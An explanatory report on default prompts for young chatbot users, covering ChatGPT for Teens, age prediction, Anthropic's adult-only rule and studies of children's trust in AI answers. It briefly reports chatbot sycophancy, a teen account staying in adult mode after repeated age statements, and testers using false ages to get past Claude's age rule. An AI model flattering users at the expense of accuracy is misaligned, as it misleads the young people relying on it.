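# Default Prompts to Check Answers and Talk to People for Young Users of AI Chatbots: Rationale and Evidence

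## What these defaults are and the argument for them

Some AI chatbots treat users under 18 differently from adults by default. They encourage these users to check what they read, point them towards people they trust, interrupt long sessions and sometimes alert a parent. OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, added such behaviour to the chatbot's rules in December 2025 and launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. The argument for these defaults depends on claims about how teenagers think, what they need from other people and how they react to prompts, and the evidence for those claims is uneven.

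Suppose a 14-year-old tells a chatbot about a fight with a best friend, who gets jealous when the 14-year-old talks to other friends. At a two-day workshop described in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026), people from AI companies, child-safety groups and universities drafted two replies to almost exactly this message. Both replies advise the teenager to wait until both friends are calm, explain how the jealousy feels without blaming the friend, and set a boundary if it goes on. The cooler reply ends by suggesting a talk with a trusted adult if the teenager feels stuck. The warmer one opens with "I'm really sorry, that hurts", includes an invented memory of the same jealousy "at your age", and ends by asking what the friend said next so that the teenager and chatbot can plan the answer together.

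ChatGPT wrote neither reply, and its adult and teen settings probably differ less than these two replies do. According to a copy of OpenAI's page for parents, *Strong safety protections with ChatGPT for Teens*, the instructions for adult accounts already tell the model to acknowledge that it is AI and to encourage real-world support when appropriate. The teen instructions specify a parent or guardian as the person to turn to. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds that with under-18s the model should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Under those instructions, an adult who described the quarrel would get practical advice in a friendly tone, perhaps with no mention of anyone else. The 14-year-old should get much the same advice and a suggestion to talk to a parent, without any invented memories of being young.

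### Defaults, options and fixed rules

A default is what the system does unless the user, a parent or the operator (the company that runs the chatbot) changes it. An optional feature, by contrast, does nothing until somebody switches it on. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), which sets out how the company's models should behave, similarly lets developers and users override default behaviours but not rules.

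ChatGPT for Teens has optional features, defaults and fixed rules, and OpenAI's phrase "on by default" covers more than one of these. Quiet Hours, which limit access to ChatGPT at set times, are optional because a parent has to link accounts and choose the times. Study Mode, which offers hints and questions in place of finished answers, becomes a default once a teenager or parent schedules it. New chats then start in that mode, but testers for Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that the teenager can leave it by deleting a short prefix. The "Reduce sensitive content" setting is on from the start and the teenager cannot turn it off, so for the teenager it works as a fixed rule. An adult whom the system has mistaken for a teenager can remove all the teen protections by proving their age through an outside company, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for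 Teens*.

Not every teen default is a restriction. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* lists a Health feature as on by default. It lets eligible US teenagers connect Apple Health data and medical records, and a parent with a linked account can turn it off.

The protective defaults fall into four groups. The first concerns accuracy and prompts users to make an *external check*, which means comparing a chatbot's answer with a source that does not depend on that chatbot, such as a textbook, an official page or a knowledgeable person. This is meant to reduce *overreliance*, which is accepting a wrong answer despite having reason or means to find out it was wrong. *Human-contact prompts* encourage the user to talk to a friend, relative, teacher or professional. A human-contact prompt that responds to signs of danger by pointing to a helpline or emergency service is a *crisis referral*. Both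 reflect a worry about *displacement*, in which users spend time with a chatbot or confide in it when they would otherwise have turned to people.

Reminders and breaks make up another group. An *identity reminder* is a repeated notice that the user is talking to a machine, and a *break prompt* is a notice during a long session that suggests stopping for a while. The last default is the *adult alert*, a message from the company to a parent, guardian or chosen contact about a young user's apparent distress. Unlike the other defaults, an alert sends information outside the conversation, to someone the young person may not have wanted to tell.

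### OpenAI's commitments and the product built on them

Lawsuits came before the commitments, and by December 2025 OpenAI faced several. The claimants allege that use of ChatGPT contributed to suicide and psychosis and that the company failed to put adequate guardrails in place, according to eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*. One case concerns Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. OpenAI has denied the allegations in that case, according to the news story *OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT*. Even if a court accepted these claims, that would not show whether a prompt to talk to somebody would have changed what happened.

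On 18 December 2025 the company added Under-18 Principles to its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out four commitments for users aged 13 to 17:

1. Put the safety of teenagers first, even at the expense of other aims.
2. Promote real-world support: point teenagers to the people in their offline lives and to resources they can trust.
3. Treat teenagers as teenagers, without talking down to them or handling them as adults.
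4. Be transparent about what they can expect.

Putting safety first can conflict with avoiding condescension. A chatbot that sent a 17-year-old to a parent over every quarrel would put safety first but be condescending, and the four headings alone don't specify how often is too often. OpenAI also describes the principles as intended behaviour, so the model may act differently in practice. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. Its chief executive, Arthur Evans, said that young people might benefit from AI tools if they balance them with human interaction. He asked for thorough supervision and for discussions with trusted adults that encourage young people to think critically about what chatbots offer. He also wanted a more protective approach for younger users, but ChatGPT for Teens puts everyone from 13 to 17 into the same product.

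ChatGPT for Teens launched on 18 August 2026. The principles require the model to urge a teenager at imminent risk of suicide to contact emergency services or crisis resources, so the headline of the Associated Press report, *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026), is misleading about suicide. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, ChatGPT for Teens uses the same app and model as the adult version, with added instructions, automatic classifiers and on-screen features that switch on when the account holder is known or suspected to be a teenager. The teen version applies automatically to users who give an age between 13 and 17 and to those OpenAI estimates to be under 18 from their account details and behaviour.

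ChatGPT has counterparts to most of the defaults defined above. The model should encourage offline relationships, and product cues identify ChatGPT as AI. Teenagers get break reminders after extended conversations, as adults do, but more often. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive safety notifications in limited high-risk situations, and OpenAI extended these notifications to eating disorders with the August launch.

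Prompts to check answers against outside sources are uncommon. The learning features in OpenAI's announcement are Study Mode, homework reminders that redirect a student who seems to be taking a shortcut, quizzes, visualisations and scheduled study hours. All of them make the student do more of the work, which may be good for learning, but a quiz written by ChatGPT tests whether the student has understood ChatGPT's answers. None of the features prompts the student to check whether those answers are right. The closest thing in the announcement is a partnership with CodeAI, an education organisation whose chief executive wants students to question the technology and catch its mistakes, but that is a lesson for the classroom, outside the product.

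The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the US children's media organisation Common Sense Media, ran more than 4,000 prompts through teen accounts before and after the launch. In October 2026 it rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, but others failed. The testers found that, despite the new rules, ChatGPT still talks like a friend when a teenager treats it like a person, which is directly relevant to the quarrel with the best friend. The institute receives funding from philanthropy and industry, including from makers of some of the products it evaluates, and says it keeps full editorial control.

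### How many young people use chatbots, and for what

The best figures on general use come from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US polling organisation. For *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17, and one parent of each, in September and October 2025. Among the teenagers, 64% said they used chatbots. The most common purposes were searching for information (57%), getting help with schoolwork (54%) and having fun (47%). Far fewer had used a chatbot for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%).

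So a default about checking answers concerns several times as many teenagers as a default about confiding in people, though a wrong homework answer usually does less harm than a bad response to despair. Use also differs widely by income and race, so a default that works badly would affect some groups more than others. One in ten teenagers overall did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, compared with one in five in households earning under $30,000 a year. Among Black teenagers, 21% reported using chatbots for emotional support, compared with 13% of Hispanic and 8% of White teenagers.

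Parents know too little about their teenagers' chatbot use for a safeguard to depend on them. Only 51% said that their teenager used chatbots, and another 28% were unsure. 42% had never talked with their teenager about chatbots. Most parents (58%) were not OK with their teenager using chatbots for emotional support, while 18% were OK with it.

A second survey, by the research organisation RAND and academic partners, covers mental health. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, questioned 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. A similar survey a year earlier had put the share at 13.1%, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). Of those who had sought such advice in the 2025 survey, 42.8% did so at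 least monthly, and 63.3% had told nobody about it, which scales up to roughly five million young Americans.

These numbers have two limitations as evidence for protecting minors. First, the sample includes people up to age 21, and the odds of use among 18- to 21-year-olds were 3.65 times those among 12- to 14-year-olds after adjustment for other characteristics, so the rate for under-18s must be lower than the overall rate. Second, the question about telling someone was about chatbot use, so the 63.3% would include a girl who had cried to her mother about school and later asked ChatGPT about the same thing without telling anyone.

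Nearly 92% of those who took the advice rated it somewhat or very helpful. The researchers caution that these ratings may reflect chatbots' *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. If so, a young person's satisfaction with the advice is poor evidence that they didn't need a second opinion.

### The argument in four premises

The argument for treating young users differently by default comes down to this:

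1. Young users judge a chatbot's answers less well than adults do.
2. They have more to lose than adults if a chatbot takes the place of other people.
3. Prompts, reminders and alerts change what they do, and for the better.
4. The cost to their freedom and privacy is small enough to accept.

The first three are empirical claims. The fourth is a moral judgement that depends partly on an empirical question, how large the drawbacks are. Any one of the four can be false while the others are true. If teenagers dismiss the prompts, the defaults achieve nothing, even if teenagers judge answers poorly. If teenagers judged answers as well as their parents do, a prompt to check would still work, but it should be a default for users of all ages.

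A supporting argument addresses why companies should make these protections defaults rather than options. OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) says that responsibility should not fall primarily on parents or young people and that companies should build safeguards in. The Pew figures give this some support. A setting that a parent must find and switch on reaches only the children whose parents know to look for it, and about half of parents believe their teenager does not use chatbots, are unsure, or have not heard of chatbots.

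Developmental science supports a narrower claim about judgement than the one in the premise. In a literature review, Neugnot-Cerioli reports that adolescents can reason well in neutral contexts but become more prone to risk when emotion, immediate rewards or peer feedback are involved. The usual explanation is that the brain systems for reward and feeling mature earlier than those for impulse control and long-term planning. The psychologist Laurence Steinberg and co-workers estimate that people reach adult-level performance on calm reasoning tasks at about 16 and develop self-restraint under pressure some years later. By that account, a 16-year-old closely resembles an adult when calmly checking a chemistry answer, but not when asking at midnight whether a friend hates them. A 13-year-old may differ from an adult in both situations. None of this research measured how well people detect a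 chatbot's errors, so applying it to chatbot use is an inference.

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, showed 284 American 11- to 15-year-olds, and a parent of each, two transcripts of a chatbot advising a student whose group had ignored their ideas. The transcripts gave similar guidance and were nearly identical in length, but in one the chatbot spoke warmly in the first person and promised to be there, while in the other it stated that AI has no feelings and kept to an informational tone. On a five-point scale, the adolescents rated the warm version higher for trust (3.95 against 3.64) and emotional closeness (3.62 against 2.83), and they more often preferred it. Parents were more likely than their children to prefer the informational version.

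This is decent evidence that a chatbot's style can raise young adolescents' trust when the advice stays much the same. We can infer little from it about whether adults would resist that style any better, because the ratings came only from adolescents. Parents and children disagreed about which chatbot to choose, but the parents were choosing for their child and the children for themselves, so the disagreement may come from being a parent rather than from mature judgement. Both groups were also reading someone else's conversation about a mild problem.

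Neugnot-Cerioli proposes a reason why young people may have more to lose. Quarrels, embarrassment and rejection show teenagers that they misjudged how others would react, which prompts them to revise an assumption or behave differently next time. A chatbot that is always available and usually agreeable gives them few such experiences. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on general research about learning from feedback and on expert consultation, and Neugnot-Cerioli says the work does not prove causal effects on long-term outcomes. Neugnot-Cerioli also thinks a chatbot can help teenagers rehearse difficult conversations, especially if they have no trusted adult to practise with.

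In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the adolescents who preferred the warm chatbot had poorer relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than the others. This complicates the remedy, because the advice to "talk to someone you trust" is easiest to follow for a child who already has such a person. A default prompt to talk to a parent may be worse than useless for a child who has nobody, or whose trouble is the parent.

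The premise that prompts change behaviour has the least support in what OpenAI has published about the product. The company's model reports now include under-18 evaluations, which measure how the model responds in difficult cases involving, for example, self-harm, eating disorders and violence. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers also measured responses. Neither set of tests covers what teenagers do after reading a response. A chatbot could make the right suggestion in every reply and pass every such test, and a teenager might still not contact anyone.

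OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* ranks safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers, while for adults the company's internal motto is to treat them like adults. This ranking does not show that a particular protection is worth its drawbacks, which differ greatly from one default to the next. A break prompt takes a second to dismiss, whereas an adult alert can reveal to a parent something that a young person has told nobody else, even though OpenAI does not let parents read the conversations. Someone could accept the argument for break prompts and reject it for adult alerts. The RAND finding that most young people who take mental health questions to a chatbot tell nobody is a reason to steer them towards someone, but it may also mean that many of them went to the chatbot because it would not tell anyone.

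## Deciding which users receive the defaults

People can open a ChatGPT account without proving their age, so OpenAI has to work out who is under 18. A 14-year-old whom the system classifies as an adult gets none of the teen version's added protections.

### From birth date to selfie

ChatGPT first sorts users by the age they give at sign-up. Anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 goes into ChatGPT for Teens. Children under 13 may not use ChatGPT, according to *Youth protection*, from the German technology news site heise.

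For users who claim to be adults, OpenAI relies on its own age estimate, which it calls age prediction. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals its model uses: how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active, how use changes over time and the person's stated age. The company's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics of conversation. A new estimate can override the stated birth date and move an account to the teen version, even after a long time in the adult one.

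If the model's age estimate is uncertain, or there is too little information to make one, the user gets the teen version. OpenAI announced that rule in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) and repeated it when the rollout began in January 2026. If a new estimate moves an adult into the teen version, they receive an email and a prompt to verify their age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes these within seven days and sends OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the images. Users can keep using ChatGPT without verifying their age, and accounts that stay in the teen version show no ads.

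The rule for uncertain cases can matter more than the quality of the estimates. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) tested several AI models on judging age from children's voices, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave no usable answer on any attempt. A service relying on it would never mistake a child for someone over 13 if it treated non-answers as children, but would do so every time if it treated them as adults. This calculation leaves out adults, all of whom the first rule would treat as children.

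### How often the system is wrong

OpenAI admits that its age predictions are imperfect but has published no error rates. The only available figure is in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system at times mistook minors for adults in roughly 12% of cases. About 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so that rate would mean about 12 million minors treated as adults. But the report does not make clear whether the 12% includes teenagers who gave their real age, which the system would not need to predict, and the rate may have changed since.

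OpenAI did worse in a test by the Youth AI Safety Institute. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that testers sent about 1,000 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults. They wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said several times that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in a reply, but none of the accounts switched to the teen version.

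This doesn't give an error rate for real teenagers. The testers may, for example, have used the chatbot at hours more typical of adults, which the model takes into account. Still, "I'm 13" is about the strongest evidence of age a conversation can contain. OpenAI's policy is to choose the teen version when in doubt, so the system must have rated these users as adults with confidence, needed more than a week, or given little weight to what they typed.

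*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), an independent review of the available methods, found no clear data on how well inferring age from behaviour works and rated the assurance it provides as low. This method also needs a lot of data about a user first, so new accounts are the hardest to judge.

A chatbot can't always tell a user's age from conversation, since a question about fractions may come from a pupil, a parent, a teacher or an adult retaking an exam. In *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 8,328 artificial Chinese dialogues that include ambiguous cases like these. Their system had to link each clue to the right person, so that it would not mistake a mother for a child because she mentioned her son's homework. It beat simply asking a language model from the same family by 6.37 points on F1,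 a score out of 100 that combines what share of minors a system finds with how often it is right when it flags one. Real teenagers may write quite differently from the generated ones. When the evidence was insufficient, the system returned "not a minor", the reverse of OpenAI's rule.

Other signals might make it unnecessary to analyse conversations. *A-GE* (2026), a research prototype that estimates age from fine movements of a phone, reached 87.7% accuracy from six seconds of data, so it misjudged about one person in eight.

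Age prediction largely misses people who are not logged in, however good the model becomes. Before the rollout, heise pointed out that the teen measures did nothing for these users or for people who lied about their age. Prediction addresses the lying, but it relies on signals tied to an account, so it has little information about someone who is logged out. OpenAI could require everyone to log in, but the age-assurance review warns that pushing people to create accounts may lead to more tracking and profiling.

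The other group is children who borrow a parent's account. Continuous age inference can detect a change of user, which the review lists as one of its advantages. OpenAI loses this advantage on verified accounts because it stops predicting age once someone passes the Persona check. A 12-year-old using a verified parent's login will therefore stay in the adult version.

### Missed minors and misplaced adults

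A *missed minor* is a young user whom the system treats as an adult. This user gets fewer break reminders and the adult rules on sexual and violent roleplay and extreme dieting. Being missed makes less difference to prompts to talk to people, because OpenAI's instructions for adults also encourage real-world support when appropriate.

An adult whom the system treats as a minor loses access to some content, may be advised to talk to a parent, and has to show their face or an ID to get the adult version. Soon after the global rollout, TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults had been given the teen version and saw the check as an invasion of privacy. Adults placed in the teen version leave a record when they complain or verify their age. A 14-year-old with the adult version has no reason to report the mistake, so complaints will make the system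 look more overcautious than it is.

A prediction model of this kind normally produces a probability, and the company chooses a cut-off above which an account counts as under 18. A lower cut-off catches more minors but also puts more adults in the teen version. Most users are adults, so even a small error rate among them affects many people. OpenAI claims over a billion weekly users, and roughly one in ten is under 18. Suppose the system misses 12% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, a figure invented for illustration. The teen version would then include 88 million minors and 45 million adults. If a lower cut-off halved the missed minors to 6% but doubled the wrongly flagged adults to 10%, the teen version would include 94 million minors and 90 million adults.

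In *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, J (2025), who advises companies on youth safety, asks how accurate age prediction must be when an error can mean treating a 13-year-old as an adult. J notes that ChatGPT has no app-store gate or credit-card check before the prediction, so nothing else would catch the mistake.

Different protections should apply at different probabilities that a user is under 18. Let *p* be that probability, *M* the harm of withholding a protection from a minor, and *A* the harm of imposing it on an adult. Imposing the protection does less expected harm than withholding it when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*A*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *M*). The cut-off should therefore be 5% if withholding the protection from a minor is 19 times as harmful as imposing it on an adult, and 50% if the two are equally harmful.

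A suggestion to talk to someone barely inconveniences an adult, so it should appear even when the likelihood that the user is a minor is fairly low. Blocking violent scenes should require a higher likelihood, because it would interfere more with an adult, such as a novelist. ChatGPT for Teens bundles these protections, so a single decision about age switches on all of them.

### Admitting teenagers or excluding them

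Anthropic, the US company behind the chatbot Claude, admits only adults, citing the heightened risk to younger users. Users confirm that they are 18 or over when they set up an account. If someone reveals in conversation that they are under 18, a classifier flags it for review, and the company disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. It has also been developing a classifier to detect subtler signs that a user is underage. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, an adult can recover a disabled account by verifying their age through Yoti, an outside company, using a selfie, an ID or Yoti's app. Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail. A separate change to its privacy policy lets Anthropic ask some flagged users for an ID and a selfie through Persona as a form of appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users*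 (2026).

Mistaking an adult for a minor does more harm under this policy, because the adult loses the whole service until they pass the check, whereas an adult misclassified on ChatGPT can still use the chatbot. By the formula above, Anthropic should want stronger evidence before acting, and so should expect to miss more minors. Neither company publishes its cut-off.

Testers for Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) of Claude got past Anthropic's rule in January and February 2026 by using false ages to create accounts representing 13- to 17-year-olds. Claude did not remove them or refuse to continue, even with substantial evidence that the user was a teenager. It often asked for the user's age before discussing sensitive topics, and when testers dodged the question it treated them as teenagers and adjusted its answers, but opening a new chat undid this. Its answers could also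 be too complex or too mature for teenagers. However, Claude consistently steered testers towards friends, trusted adults, counsellors and doctors, and every chat had a notice below it saying that Claude can make mistakes and that users should verify its responses.

A 15-year-old who gives a false birth date initially gets the adult version of both ChatGPT and Claude. If the company notices, OpenAI keeps the account open and adds protections, while Anthropic closes it. The threat of closure gives the teenager a reason to hide their age from Claude, along with details about school and parents that would help it answer suitably. A teenager who loses the account may also move to a chatbot with weaker safeguards, though nobody has published figures on where such users go.

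Fowler wants OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until its protections work. That would stop OpenAI from marketing to teenagers a product that the institute considers unsafe. But the institute's test suggests that OpenAI could not enforce the restriction with age prediction. Teenagers who now give their real age would have a reason to lie, and those who lied would get the adult version. The restriction would need much stronger age checks to work, which every adult would have to go through.

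### One setting for everyone under 18

The Youth AI Safety Institute cites a 2026 survey by its parent organisation in which 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used AI chatbots. The users therefore include children younger than OpenAI's rules allow. OpenAI's published system sorts people only into under 18 and 18 or over. If a nine-year-old entered an adult birth date and the system detected that the user was under 18, it would probably place the child in a product for 13- to 17-year-olds.

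A single setting for this whole age range is hard to defend on developmental grounds. By Steinberg's estimates, a 17-year-old asking a chemistry question is closer to an adult than to a nine-year-old. The defaults could vary by age as follows, though no study has tested this approach.

| Default | Age 9 | Age 13 | Age 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking an answer | Look at it together with an adult | Compare it with one named source, such as the textbook | Choose a suitable source, with a hint about which part is doubtful |
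| Talking to someone | A parent or teacher, for most worries | A choice of trusted adults, for serious or recurring problems | Friends and professionals as well as family, and seldom for an ordinary quarrel |
| Taking breaks | Short sessions that a parent sets | Reminders that the teenager can dismiss | Reminders that the teenager can reschedule |
| Alerting an adult | A parent knows about the account from the start | Only for serious danger | Only for serious danger, with a say in who hears |

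It is hard to know whether a user is 9, 13 or 17. According to the age-assurance review, behavioural data is unlikely to easily distinguish a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. For users under 18, companies could rely on stated age, but some 14-year-olds would claim to be 17 if that gave them more freedom. A parent could confirm a child's age by linking accounts, but this would help only families where a parent takes part. Two broad age bands, divided at around 13 or 14, seem more realistic than a separate setting for each year of age.

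### Mild prompts for every age

If a prompt does adults little enough harm, the company can show it without predicting age. About one in ten ChatGPT users is under 18, so *p* is about 10% for an account the company knows nothing else about. Under the formula, such an account should get a prompt if withholding it from a minor is more than nine times as harmful as showing it to an adult. If adults also benefit from the prompt, *A* is zero or less and age doesn't affect the decision.

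Companies already show some of these prompts to all users. OpenAI introduced break reminders for everyone before it had a teen version, and Claude's notice about mistakes appears for everyone. Prompts shown to all users also reach people who have lied about their age, without requiring anyone to submit a selfie for an age check. Because these prompts don't change when users turn 18, they also reach young adults, who the RAND survey found were more likely than young teenagers to ask a chatbot for mental health advice.

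The main objection to giving every user the defaults is that it is paternalistic. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for the chatbot, asks Claude to give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. But it warns against a rigid rule of always recommending professional help, because a model trained to follow the rule when it doesn't serve the person might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person's needs. It is also hard to word a default for all ages. "Talk to your mum or dad" is useful to a nine-year-old and absurd to most 40-year-olds, while "talk to someone you trust" suits both but gives the child less to act on.

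Showing the prompts to every user could not replace age checks for limits on sexual content or alerts to parents, because applying those measures to an adult by mistake would be too harmful. It would make errors in age prediction less serious, because a minor mistaken for an adult would lose the stricter protections but still see the suggestion to check an answer or talk to someone.

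## Prompts to check an answer against an outside source

A prompt to check an answer helps only someone who can judge between two sources that disagree. Children begin to do this before they start school. Psychologists study the ability with selective-trust experiments, in which a child watches one person name familiar objects correctly and another name them incorrectly, for example by calling a car a ball. Both people then use the same made-up word for different unfamiliar objects, and the experimenter asks the child which object the word names. From about age four, children tend to side with the person who was right earlier.

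In *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* (Schütte, Mani and Behne, 2020), 42 five-year-olds in Germany watched two women on a screen disagree about which of two unfamiliar objects was a "Mido". The children heard the women name ordinary things only afterwards, when one of them called a baby a car. When the experimenter then asked for the Mido, 69% of the children picked the object that the accurate woman had pointed to, and just over half of those children gave her reliability as the reason. A user who notices a chatbot's mistake needs the same skill to reconsider its earlier answers. But these children could tell who was unreliable because they already knew what a baby was. People often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, which gives them fewer chances to notice its mistakes.

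Young children also consider whether someone has been accurate when the stakes are higher. In the field experiment in *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children*, strangers tried to get 3- to 6-year-olds to leave with them. Most of the 5- and 6-year-olds refused if the stranger had told them something inaccurate.

### Trust in machines

Children also judge robots by their accuracy. Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, had 120 Singaporean children aged 3 to 5 watch either a robot or a human adult name familiar objects. The children trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate human. Older children distrusted inaccurate robots and humans about equally, while younger children distrusted the inaccurate robot more than the inaccurate human.

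Young children seem to favour voice assistants over people as sources of scientific explanations. Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, asked 310 American children aged 4 to 6 to choose between an assistant such as Alexa and either another child or a teacher. For each of five science topics, the children said whom they would ask and then heard an explanation from each source. One explanation gave a mechanism and the other was circular (the lights turn on because the switch is on). Children preferred the assistant to both the other child and the teacher. When the alternative was another child, those who chose the assistant did so about as often when its explanations were circular as when they gave a mechanism. The quality of the explanations mattered more when the alternative was a teacher, and six-year-olds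 favoured the teacher more than four-year-olds did.

The comparison was biased towards the assistant, because each child picked the assistant they knew best while the teacher was a picture of a generic teacher. The circular explanations were also uninformative rather than false. The study therefore shows where young children would turn first, but is much weaker evidence of whether they would believe an error.

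A description alone can also change whom children trust. In *The Minds That Matter* (Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi, 2025), 6- to 9-year-olds saw robots that differed only in colour and in what the experimenter said about them. On factual questions, the children trusted a robot described as able to think and remember over one described as able to feel happy or sad. Children may likewise trust a chatbot because of its reputation for intelligence, before they have seen it get anything right.

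Only one of these studies gave adults the same task. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024), 168 children aged 4 to 7 and 168 adults played eight rounds of a word-guessing game with a human or robot partner on video. The partner suggested the right word in the first four rounds and a wrong one in the last four. In the first round, before anyone knew how good the partner was, about 61% of the children and 81% of the adults followed its suggestion. By the last round, 11% to 25% of the children and 32% to 46% of the adults still did, depending on the version of the game. In an exploratory analysis, six- and seven-year-olds lost modestly more trust than adults after the errors (*d* = 0.31, about a third of a standard deviation). Four- and five-year-olds did not differ reliably from either group.

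The adults played alone online, while the children had an experimenter and a parent with them, so the adults may have paid less attention. Still, the result counts against the assumption that younger people are always more gullible. We can't infer much from it about a 15-year-old using a chatbot, partly because the game sounded a buzzer after every wrong guess, whereas a chatbot's wrong answers look the same as its right ones.

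### Finding errors without a buzzer

Children can spot an AI's errors if they can work out the answer themselves. Dangol, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AI just keeps guessing*, gave 21 children aged 6 to 11 visual puzzles in which coloured grids change according to a hidden rule. The children solved puzzles and then watched GPT-4o attempt them. They had expected it to succeed (one six-year-old's reason was that "AI kind of knows everything"), and they laughed when it failed. Even those who could not yet read fluently saw the mistakes, because they could tell by looking at the grid.

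These were group sessions with adults present and no comparison group, so they show what children can do in good conditions. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a puzzle that a current model gets wrong might be too hard for a nine-year-old, who would then have no correct answer to compare with the model's.

Knowing the subject helps in the same way. According to earlier research that Dangol and colleagues review, children who know a lot about Pokémon or Star Wars readily catch ChatGPT's mistakes about them. Children are more likely to trust it too much on unfamiliar subjects, where they may judge an answer by how it looks. Some students trusted ChatGPT's wrong answer to a multiplication problem because its steps looked logical.

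Teenagers miss errors too. *The Illusion of Understanding* (Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues, 2025) observed 63 students aged 14 and 15 using ChatGPT for science problems. The students often failed to notice that an answer was too vague, and often stopped without asking a follow-up question. In an experiment reported in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), final-year high-school students solved mathematical puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of them wrong. The students adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time. Few current chatbots would be wrong on half of a student's schoolwork, so the figure is better evidence of how students treat wrong answers than of how often they meet them.

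Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, planted errors less obviously. In their workshops, 115 students aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots. If a student's instructions to the chatbot were vague, the software secretly rewrote its replies to be fluent but wrong. The researchers report what the students built and how they explained it, but not what share of the planted errors they noticed.

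Younger students wanted chatbots to sound more confident than older students did. On a scale from 1 to 3, primary-school and middle-school students set their chatbots' confidence at 2.68 and 2.62 on average, compared with 2.29 among high-school students, who instead made their chatbots more open about their limits. The age groups attended different programmes, one of them online, so age may not explain the difference.

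Some of the middle schoolers also had an unusual idea of trustworthiness. They designed 10 of their 34 hobby chatbots to give wrong or nonsensical answers, and one student called such a chatbot "pretty trustworthy" because it did what it was meant to do. That makes sense for the person who built it, but other users would not know that it was meant to be wrong.

Another middle schooler noticed a chatbot making things up and added a rule telling it to double-check its information. The student thought this had helped a lot, because the words "double check the information" then appeared in the chatbot's displayed reasoning. But the software deliberately inserted errors until a student's instructions were clear and specific enough, so the new rule could have ended the errors without the chatbot checking anything. A chatbot's statement that it has checked an answer is easy to mistake for a check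 against an outside source.

Surveys of trust are less informative about these skills. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, surveyed 153 Chinese middle-school students and interviewed some of them. The students reported fairly high trust in chatbots, used them mainly for schoolwork, and tended to overestimate their knowledge of AI. But high trust is not overreliance if the chatbot is usually right. Students' self-reports may also be a poor guide to their behaviour. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, compared questionnaires with behaviour among 13- to 15-year-olds and found that students' views of AI did not reliably predict how carefully they handled its answers.

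None of these chatbot studies compared young users with adults, and adults make similar mistakes. The university students in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) caught invented references, which are easy to look up, but missed subtler errors such as flawed reasoning. The same paper cites evidence that medical trainees were only 55% accurate at detecting hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI presents as fact. It is therefore plausible, but unproven, that teenagers judge a chatbot's answers less well than adults do.

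### When a check is worth the time

Even someone who is good at checking should not check everything. A check is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* the chance that the check catches the error, *L* the loss if nobody catches it, and *c* the cost of checking.

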